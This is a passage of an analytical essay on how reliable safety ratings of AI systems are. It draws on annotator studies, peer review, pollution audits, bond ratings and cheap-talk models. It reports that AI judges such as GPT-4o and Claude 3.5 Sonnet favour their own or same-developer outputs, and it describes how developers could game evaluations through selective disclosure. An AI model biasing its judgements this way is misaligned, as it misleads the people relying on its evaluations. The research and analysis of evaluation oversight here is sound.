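Agreement was much lower in a study of AI-generated images. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups to rate 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Each pair got 20 to 30 ratings, and the overall reliability was 0.24. But the researchers had deliberately picked pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed, so agreement on an ordinary set would probably be higher.

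Specialists with written guidelines can do far better. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), annotators with backgrounds in AI safety reached an average kappa of 0.85 on one kind of safety judgement and 0.74 on another. Their agreement fell to 0.63 for image edits requested with bad intentions, because the edited image sometimes doesn't make clear what the person wanted. Agreement is also high when the question is close to factual. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored developers' and outsiders' reports on AI models for what they covered, and reached an alpha of 0.75 for reports published with a model and 0.83 for later reports. These results support the approach of Stanford's transparency index, which grades only disclosure.

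### Why safety raters disagree

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons raters disagree: they misunderstood the task, the instructions were unclear, or they hold different values. The researchers used an existing set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people. They built a simple statistical model of each person's labels to find which features of a conversation led that person to call it unsafe.

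Some raters apparently misread the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but they marked a conversation as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot refused to go along. Others marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. The experts who set the reference answers considered changing the subject acceptable, but the instructions didn't settle whether it was. Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough, and raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe medical advice, while those with less education tended to accept it.

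A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement alike. It may remove the misreadings, but it also removes the objections of anyone whose values are in the minority. Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training for misreadings, clearer rules for ambiguity, and deliberation where values differ. They concede that ambiguity can be hard to tell from a difference in values, because making a vague rule precise often means choosing whose values to apply.

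Demographic groups differ only slightly in their ratings. In the image study, the probability that a randomly chosen woman gave a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed most about prompts of medium to high harm. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompt, such as whether it involved harm to children, explained 27%.

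Differences between people still matter, because two people of the same age, sex and education can have very different standards, as the psychiatrists did. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier studies in which a person's moral values or individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than their demographic group did. A panel balanced by age and sex may therefore not be balanced in its opinions about safety.

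People disagree more widely about the overall danger of AI than annotators do about single prompts and answers, and differences in knowledge may be part of the reason. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. He asked how well they knew several concepts from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as preserving themselves. He found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. People who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn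 off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research, but the data fit equally well with people who already worry about AI choosing to read about it. A correlation of −0.23 also means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Much of that correlation may come from a handful of safety researchers, about 9% of those who stated their occupation, because they knew the concepts best and rejected the idea that risks are overstated far more firmly than academics did. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and he acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

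He also gave participants a short text to read, usually a warning about the dangers of technology, and it changed their opinions very little. One short text is a weak test of whether knowledge matters, but the result suggests that giving a panel more to read won't necessarily make its members agree.

### Peer review, grants and job ratings

Scientists have rated one another's work for much longer than anyone has rated AI systems. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Between reviewers of the same manuscript, the average intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. Studies of more manuscripts tended to find lower agreement, so the small studies may have overestimated it.

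NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice tested whether whole committees agree. In 2014 its organisers sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, each of which used several reviewers per paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees made opposite decisions on 43 papers, or 26%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the acceptance rate of about 22.5%, would have disagreed on about 35%. At the observed rate of disagreement, each committee would have rejected more than half the papers that the other accepted. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23%, and that a second run of the process would have changed about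 half the list of accepted papers.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement about grants. *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* describes how they recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 cancer research applications. Reviewers' scores for the same application were hardly more alike than their scores for different ones. But all 25 applications were good enough for the institutes to have funded them, some after a revision, so reviewers may still be able to tell good applications from bad ones.

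Ratings of employees are more reliable. In *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, a meta-analysis by Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), the average reliability for overall job performance was 0.52 between two supervisors and 0.42 between two colleagues of the same rank. The Spearman–Brown formula shows what such figures imply for a panel:

| Who rates what | One rater | Three raters | Seven raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
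|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, an AI's limits | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 42 |
| Psychiatrists, all factors pooled | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 11 |
| Reviewers, journal manuscripts | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 8 |
| Colleagues, job performance | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Supervisors, job performance | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 4 |

These figures carry over to AI only roughly. Journal review is the closest match to a panel like the AI Safety Index's, because the reviewers read the same documents and mostly can't check the claims in them. An author who misreports an experiment can fool every reviewer, and a developer could fool a whole panel in the same way. Job ratings are closer to surveys of a developer's staff, since each colleague sees a different part of someone's work. That lowers agreement, but each additional rater brings new evidence. Seven supervisors who each watched a different month of work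 would tell an employer more than seven who all read the same report, even if the two groups had the same reliability.

Peer reviewers also usually judge one paper among thousands, whereas only a few companies build the strongest AI models. A researcher who rates a rival's model therefore knows which company a low rating would hurt. Whether raters mark down their competitors is a separate question from how well they agree.

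### AI models as raters

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can repeat its ratings exactly if its settings stay the same. But different AI judges disagree with one another too. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and any two of them, even two from the same developer, gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the answers.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated graders that researchers use in red-teaming, ranging from a search for refusal phrases to AI judges with detailed instructions. All eight graded the same 1,040 answers from Meta's open models Llama 2 and Llama 3, and one of the researchers labelled every answer by hand. The graders' agreement with these labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81, and an AI judge with explicit criteria agreed most closely.

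The eight graders all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, or 89%. But they split on 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had found harmful, compared with 73 of the other 992. One grader rated Llama 2 as easier to misuse and another rated Llama 3 as easier to misuse, so a company could have picked the grader that gave its model the better rating. The researcher's own labels showed little difference between the two models.

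Some of the disagreement came from plain error, such as a grader flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs, and some came from different definitions of harm. For example, when asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which some graders counted as harmful and others as a joke. The researcher's labels are only one person's opinion, so a low kappa doesn't prove that a grader was wrong.

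An AI judge can look cautious and still miss many unsafe answers. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that people overturned about 11% of an AI judge's "unsafe" verdicts but under 2% of its "safe" ones, and interprets this as a sign that the judge errs on the side of caution. Suppose a judge with these error rates calls 950 answers safe and 50 unsafe. People would overturn about 16 of the "safe" verdicts and about six of the "unsafe" ones, so the judge would have missed 16 of some 60 unsafe answers, or about a quarter. When unsafe answers are rare, a small error rate among the "safe" verdicts matters more than a large one among the "unsafe" verdicts.

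AI judges represent some people's opinions poorly. Rastogi and colleagues had a small Google model rate the same images that their human raters had scored. The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's scores was only 0.02, and it rose to 0.23 when the researchers told the model which demographic group to represent. Larger models may well do better.

AI models can favour their own work when they rate it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that GPT-4 could tell its own unlabelled summaries of news articles from those of people and two other models about 74% of the time. When they trained weaker models to recognise their own writing better, those models also came to prefer it more strongly. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI judges with human experts on more than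 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the experts' ratings could justify, and they also favoured other models from the same developer.

Hiding the names, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4 judged OpenAI's models, is therefore only a partial remedy. Both studies concern the general quality of answers, so they don't show how large the effect is in safety ratings. The effect can't have been overwhelming in the 2025 exchange, because Claude Opus 4's scores put OpenAI's o3 among the safest models. A judge from a company with no model in the comparison would be a better precaution, although it may have learned from the same data or even from one of the competing models.

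### When raters agree and are wrong

A shared error can make raters agree more while making their ratings less accurate. In the invented example, the ICC was 0.56 when the true standard deviation between systems was 10 points. Now suppose that some developers supply flattering test reports and others don't, and that this shifts everyone's ratings of a system by an amount with a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance between systems rises from 100 to 125, and the ICC rises to 125/205, or 0.61.

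In the image study, Rastogi and colleagues compared their 637 raters with annotators trained in safety policy and with two automated safety filters. The trained annotators and both filters agreed that 51% of the images were safe. Compared with the 637 raters, however, all three often missed images that showed bias against a group, such as a stereotype. Similar policies may have led all three to overlook the same things. The 637 raters can also make mistakes, but because their backgrounds differ, they are less likely to all make the same ones.

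Guidelines have a similar drawback, because they can make raters consistent without making them right. The specialists who reached a kappa of 0.85 were following written rules. If such rules don't mention a danger, everyone who follows them will tend to pass it. Jafari and colleagues make a related objection to longer training sessions, after which experts might agree only because they had persuaded one another.

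To measure how accurate ratings are, researchers have to compare them with something other than more ratings. METR timed programmers in a trial and found that AI had slowed them down, although they believed on average that it had made them faster. Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the NeurIPS papers of 2014 with the number of citations the papers later received. They found no correlation among accepted papers and some correlation among rejected ones, and concluded that the process was good at recognising poor papers and bad at recognising excellent ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but they come from thousands of people who never saw the reviews.

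## How much does a stake in the outcome change a rating?

Even raters without a stake disagree about safety, as the three psychiatrists did. An employee might rate a model more highly than an outsider does because she owns shares in the company, because of what she has seen there, or because of the kind of person who takes such a job. To isolate the effect of the stake, researchers have to change it for some raters, chosen at random, and compare both groups' ratings with an independent measurement. An experiment with pollution auditors in India came close to this.

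### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside firm audit them every year. The auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the factory's water and air, and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Among other safeguards, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors probably often skipped some of them.

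For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants required to have this type of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a four-part reform and left the other 240 under the old rules.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
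- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups.

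| | Old rules | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The dust readings suggest that auditors had been choosing values low enough for a factory to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Under the old rules, nearly three quarters of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Even after the reform, auditors reported far more readings in that range than the colleges did.

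Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so some may have run their filters harder that day. This could explain part of the 29-point gap, but it can't explain why the reform shrank the gap, because factories in both groups knew the dates.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when the audit was under the reform. An auditor's severity therefore changed with the rules it worked under. Auditors under the old rules all had much the same stake, so averaging across them wouldn't have removed their shared bias toward leniency.

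The reformed plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for some of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. More honest ratings led only the worst polluters to clean up, and those were the plants the regulator was most likely to punish. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power or water more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when the reading was less than 50% over the limit.

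### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every reformed plant got all four. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. Without checks, an auditor can pocket the higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If plants choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements still has a reason to invent them.

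Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. The other plants had no such jump. The bonuses probably made auditors more honest, provided nothing else changed at the reformed plants then.

There is weaker evidence that the checks alone improved accuracy. When the colleges began checking plants under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at those plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

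The Gujarat trial has no comparable evidence on the effect of who pays. It supports a package that included repeat checks and bonuses, so paying AI evaluators from a central fund, rather than having developers pay them, might achieve little without those other measures. The same firms behaved differently under the two systems, so the improvement can't be due to better firms joining the reform or to auditors simply being richer.

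The 29-point gap, too, reflects more than the effect of the stake. An auditor paid 24,000 rupees might invent a reading to save the cost of measuring, even if the factory didn't care what the reading was. Part of the gap therefore comes from poorly paid auditors skipping the work, though the readings they invented suited the client.

### Marking down rivals

A rival's stake has the opposite effect. *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) studied this in a laboratory version of scientific publishing, in which people drew pictures instead of writing papers. Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, gives the details. In each round, the 144 participants drew an image on a computer, submitted it to one of several exhibitions, and scored three other people's images from 0 to 10. Artists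 and reviewers didn't know each other's names. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for the artist.

*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of research on peer rating, describes a game in which participants submitted images to exhibitions and reviewed each other's work. In one version, every displayed image earned a fixed sum, and reviewers gave similar scores to competitors in their own exhibition and to other artists. In the other, the successful artists divided the reward, so reviewers gained when a competitor in their exhibition was rejected, and some deliberately marked these competitors down. Submitting to the same exhibition was therefore not enough to make reviewers unfair, but some became unfair when a rival's success cost them money.

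Reviewers also agreed less with one another under competition, which makes sense if an image has one reviewer who competes with the artist and two who don't. If the competitor takes off three points, the average falls by only one, but the competitor's score stands out from the other two.

The experimenters then asked 620 outsiders to rate the images. Judged by these ratings, reviewers rejected more good images when competing artists shared the reward, and accepted more poor ones when the reward was fixed. A safety regulator may prefer the mistake of rejecting good work, since wrongly passing a dangerous system can do more harm than wrongly delaying a safe one.

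People seem to behave similarly at work. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) analyses ratings that employees gave one another. Employees who had met the requirements for promotion received lower ratings from their peers but higher ratings from everyone else. Peers were generous to colleagues who didn't yet qualify, which the paper suggests may have helped to hide the lower ratings they gave to those who did. The lower ratings could also be accurate, since promotions weren't assigned at random and someone close to promotion may become a worse colleague in ways that only peers notice.

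### Does it help to admit a conflict?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed experimentally that disclosing a conflict of interest, the easiest remedy, can backfire. People who learned of an adviser's conflict generally didn't discount the advice enough. Disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate more. They may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or because they feel that fair warning has made exaggeration acceptable, which psychologists call moral licensing.

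Suppose an AI system has a true safety score of 60 out of 100. An evaluator with a hidden stake rates it 70, and a trusting reader believes her. If she discloses the stake, she might rate it 80 instead, and the reader might take off five points. The reader then believes the score is 75, which is further from the truth than 70. Disclosure helps in this example only if the reader takes off more than the ten points the evaluator added.

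Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested the two reasons for exaggeration in further experiments and found that both could make advice more biased. Other researchers' results are mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties or professional norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They reply that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas a doctor with a conflict usually believes her own advice, so her patient sees no sign of deliberate lying. This argument is good and probably applies to most AI evaluators too. But Cain co-wrote the original study, so he isn't a neutral judge of experiments that found otherwise.

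In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added reputation to an experiment in which advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins and gained if a client overestimated one of the jars. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Whether competition helps depends on who the client is. A person who overpays for a jar has a reason to find a better adviser next time. Gujarat's auditors also competed for clients, but their clients were the factories they audited, which had a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

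The developer of an AI system is usually also the evaluator's client, so competition between evaluators may not protect the public. Disclosing a conflict of interest still helps regulators and courts, which can exclude the evaluator, but it is much less useful to readers who have only one report and must guess how many points to take off the rating.

### Bond ratings and drug trials

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but now the companies that issue the bonds usually do. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's ratings of the same bonds as a benchmark for S&P's. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings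 rose and the difference disappeared.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the bond was riskier. This makes it less likely that S&P just became more optimistic about bonds in general. But nobody assigned the payment model at random, and S&P might have changed its methods around the same time.

A higher rating may still be accurate. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that an agency with a contract learns more from the issuer, including facts that aren't public. Agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, and their more optimistic ratings were associated with higher profits later. The two studies are compatible, since an agency could learn more from its clients and also rate them more generously. AI evaluators who give up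 some independence for access are making a similar trade. With bonds, researchers can eventually count the defaults to judge whether the trade was worthwhile.

Two more recent comparisons don't settle the matter because each includes only one agency paid by the users of its ratings, so a reader can't separate the effect of the payment model from the quality of that firm. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers, and worse at ranking companies by risk. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

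The size of the stake seems to matter as well as its source. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged more accurately than the team closer to the business side. An organisation may therefore get better ratings by assigning them to staff who work apart from the people who deal with customers, even if the same party still pays.

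Charging the users of a rating doesn't remove every conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) points out that an investor who owns a company's bonds may want a favourable rating, and one who has bet against the company may want a bad one. Insurers or campaign groups that paid for AI safety ratings would also have preferences about the results.

Companies sponsor many of the trials of their own medical products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compares sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Earlier reviews had found that sponsored drug studies more often favour the sponsor's product, and the Cochrane reviewers concluded that standard tools for assessing the risk of bias don't explain the pattern. The 2017 version covered 75 papers, according to Cochrane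 Primary Care Group's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Nineteen reported the apparent size of the treatments' benefits, but the reviewers couldn't combine them because the papers reported their data differently and the results varied too much. The evidence therefore shows that sponsorship goes with favourable results more clearly than it shows how much a sponsored trial exaggerates a drug's benefit.

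This association could have innocent causes, because a company has reason to pay for trials of drugs it already expects to work. But a sponsor can also influence the result by choosing what the trial tests, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Someone who checks whether the researchers ran the trial properly may find nothing wrong. AI developers could do the same by letting outsiders test a new model only for dangers it is unlikely to pose.

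### How far this carries over to AI

Some AI judges favour models from their own developer, but this is weak evidence of how money or loyalty affects people. The other fields are a better guide to human raters, although they differ from AI in several important ways.

The market for AI evaluations is much smaller. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, and an audit team could serve up to 15 plants. A team with 15 clients would lose about 7% of its work if one dropped it for being too honest, while an AI evaluator with two clients would lose half. Random assignment would still stop a developer from choosing the most lenient evaluator, but with so few evaluators, each would expect to be assigned the same developer again before long. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client, which is certainly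 true of AI. They also think auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but that, judging by recent American history, this isn't enough without oversight.

When Illinois begins to require audits in 2028, developers will hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The share of false findings may differ from Gujarat's 29%, because factories there paid less for an audit than the required work cost, and AI evaluators often have motives besides money, such as concern about the technology. METR takes no fee, but a developer could still withdraw METR's access, and none of these studies measures how strongly that threat affects a rating.

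Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. An engineering college could take a second sample from the same chimney as the auditor, but an evaluator's conclusions about an AI company may depend on internal logs, unreleased models and private conversations, which a second team can't examine unless the developer agrees. Developers can also decline an audit more easily than factories can. Even in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a factory for not submitting a report, about 30% of the plants in the experiment didn't submit one in a given year. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were especially likely to avoid submitting one under the old rules.

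Repeat checks would work for some parts of a safety rating. If an evaluator reports that a model succeeded in 20% of its attempts to break into a test network, a second team can run the same test on the same version. It would need many attempts, because if the true success rate is 20%, two honest teams that each try 50 times will typically differ by about 8 percentage points by chance. With 500 attempts each, the typical difference falls to about 2.5 points, and a slanted report would be easier to spot. Automation often makes that many attempts practical.

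But a second team can't use the same method to check a judgement that the overall risk of catastrophe is "very low". Gujarat's auditors invented numbers, which is relatively easy to expose. An AI evaluator who reports every number correctly can still choose easy tests, accept the developer's explanation of a strange result, or soften the conclusion. Repeat checks would therefore protect the parts of a rating that leave the least room for judgement. AI safety ratings also have no close equivalent to the defaults that later reveal a bad bond rating.

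The Art Exhibition Game applies best to rival developers rating each other in private. Leading developers compete for many of the same customers and investors, which resembles the version of the game with a shared reward. But the game's reviewers were anonymous and its artists couldn't respond, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

Employees are the hardest raters to match with any of these studies, because many of them own shares in the developer but would also suffer if its system caused a catastrophe. Suppose an employee's shares gain $200,000 if a model comes out on time, and she would accept a 1% risk of death only for at least $100,000, which values her life at $10 million. Out of pure self-interest, she should oppose the release only if she thinks the model has more than a 2% chance of killing her. The chance that her answer decides the release doesn't change this threshold, because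 it affects the gain and the loss equally. Two per cent is an enormous risk for a single model, so sharing the danger gives her little selfish reason to be careful about smaller risks. If she also cares about everyone else the model might kill, she should object at a far lower risk.

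## What can still be learned from a rater who has a stake?

An employee who owns shares in a developer may overrate its AI model, but she also knows things about it that outsiders don't. Readers who know the direction and rough size of her bias can still learn something from her rating. Economists have calculated how much readers can learn, using mathematical models simple enough to solve by hand.

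### Why a biased expert can only give coarse grades

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. An expert who knows the truth sends a message to a reader, who then acts on it. Economists call this cheap talk because sending the message carries no direct penalty and nobody can check it.

In a simple example, a system's true safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants to rate the system as accurately as possible, and its loss is the square of its error. The developer wants a rating that is higher than the truth by *b*, and its loss is the square of the distance from that target. If *b* = 0.05, the developer wants a system with a true safety of 0.60 to be rated 0.65.

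The regulator can't rely on an exact number from the developer. If the regulator believed the number, the developer would add 0.05 to it. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.05, the developer would add 0.10, and no discount would be large enough.

Broad grades can keep a developer's report honest, because exaggerating by a whole grade may overshoot the rating it wants. Suppose the grades are low (below 0.13), medium (0.13 to 0.47) and high (above 0.47), and the regulator rates the system at the midpoint of the reported grade (0.07, 0.30 or 0.73). A developer whose system is at 0.40 wants a rating of 0.45. It honestly reports "medium", because the resulting 0.30 is only 0.15 too low, while "high" would give it 0.73, which is 0.28 too high.

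Each cut-point must be where the developer is indifferent between adjacent grades. At a true safety of 0.47 it wants about 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73. In general, each grade must be 4*b* wider than the one below it. Here the widths are 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, which fill the scale. Four grades would need a total width of more than 1.2, so three is the maximum.

| Developer's bias *b* | Most grades possible | Range of the top grade | Regulator's typical error |
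|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.47 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 to 1 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.29 |

If the rater's bias is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the rating and might as well rate every system 0.5. With a smaller bias, low ratings are more precise than high ones. With a bias of 0.05, "low" locates a system within a range of 0.13, while "high" covers more than half the scale.

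The developer is also worse off when it isn't believed. Its average loss is always the regulator's plus *b*², which comes to about 0.018 with three grades. If it could commit to reporting exact numbers honestly, its loss would be only 0.0025. A developer with a modest bias therefore has a selfish reason to want its claims to be checkable by outsiders.

Three grades is the upper limit. The regulator may also ignore everything the developer says, in which case the developer has no reason to say anything informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such graded outcomes exist, and the theorem still holds.

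The most important assumption is that the developer wants a rating only slightly higher than the true one. That could be true of a company that expects to pay for any accident. A company that wants the highest possible rating regardless of the truth would always report the top grade, so readers would learn nothing from its reports. Nobody knows how large *b* is for a real AI company, and it probably varies with the question.

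METR wanted Anthropic's staff to give percentages instead of choosing between broad answers. In this model, readers learn more from percentages only if the staff's bias is small. Staff with a large bias would inflate their percentages until readers could learn no more from them than from two or three broad answers.

### When silence is bad news

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. It describes models in which people can withhold information but can't lie, because readers can verify whatever they disclose. Surprisingly, this can be enough to make people disclose everything.

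Suppose five developers have run the same safety test and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If all five kept quiet, readers would assume that each had the average score of 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 would publish. Readers would then assume that the silent ones average 40, so the developer with 60 would publish too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 would also publish. Only the developer with the lowest score would stay silent, and readers could infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

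If readers know that the evidence exists, unravelling implies that the AI Safety Index reviewers who treated missing evidence as an F were right and the more forgiving ones were naive. But if only three quarters of developers ran the test, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and readers can't tell who ran it, developers that scored below 33 do better by staying silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test and would average 50 if they had, and the other half average about 17, so readers' best guess for a silent developer is about 33. A developer that scored 10 therefore gains about 23 points by not disclosing its score.

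Unravelling also stops early if disclosure has other downsides for the developer, such as revealing a trade secret or helping an attacker. If these are as bad for a developer as losing 10 points, every developer that scored below 20 stays silent. Readers rate the silent developers at 10, while a developer with a score of 18 would end up with the equivalent of 8 if it published. Some silent developers have an innocent reason for secrecy, but readers can't tell which ones.

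Readers also have to be suspicious enough. In the experiments on conflicts of interest, people discounted biased advice too little even after the adviser admitted the conflict. Silence is easier to overlook than an admission, so ordinary readers probably make even less allowance for it.

The most useful remedy is to announce tests and reviews before anyone knows their results. For example, Anthropic let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the company's risk report. Developers could also publish a list of the tests they plan to run. Without such a list, a developer can run 20 tests and publish only the five best results, which can mislead readers even though every published number is true.

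Readers can verify a test score but not a claim that the overall risk is very low. Most statements in a system card are somewhere in between, because a false one could lead to a lawsuit or a scandal even if nobody can check it immediately.

### Experts with opposite stakes

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan asked whether a reader should consult a second biased expert. In their model, both experts know the truth and speak one after the other. The reader always gains from consulting both if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

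In a simplified example, a system's true safety is 60 out of 100. Its developer wants a rating of 65 and a rival wants 55. The regulator knows how far above or below the true score each of them wants the rating to be. The developer proposes a rating first. The regulator accepts it unless the rival proposes one at least 10 points lower, in which case the regulator accepts the rival's.

The regulator ignores objections of less than 10 points because the rival would make them even against an honest developer. If the developer honestly says 60, the rival can therefore only bring the rating down to 50 or less. But 50 is no closer than 60 to the 55 the rival wants, so it has nothing to gain by objecting. If the developer says 65, the rival proposes 55 and gets it. The developer then ends up 10 points below the 65 it wants, instead of five. Smaller exaggerations also leave the developer worse off,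 so its best choice is to be honest.

The rule fails at the bottom of the scale, for the systems that a regulator most needs to recognise. If the true safety is 4, the developer can claim 9, because the rival can't propose a number 10 points lower. If the rival spoke first and the developer could object, the problem would move to the top of the scale, where it does less harm. Krishna and Morgan proved that two statements in sequence can't reveal the truth in every case, although a longer debate with rebuttals sometimes can.

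Real rivals rarely know as much as this rule requires. In the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, each company knew its own models better than the other's. A rival that is honestly mistaken by 15 points would raise a false objection, and the regulator would accept it.

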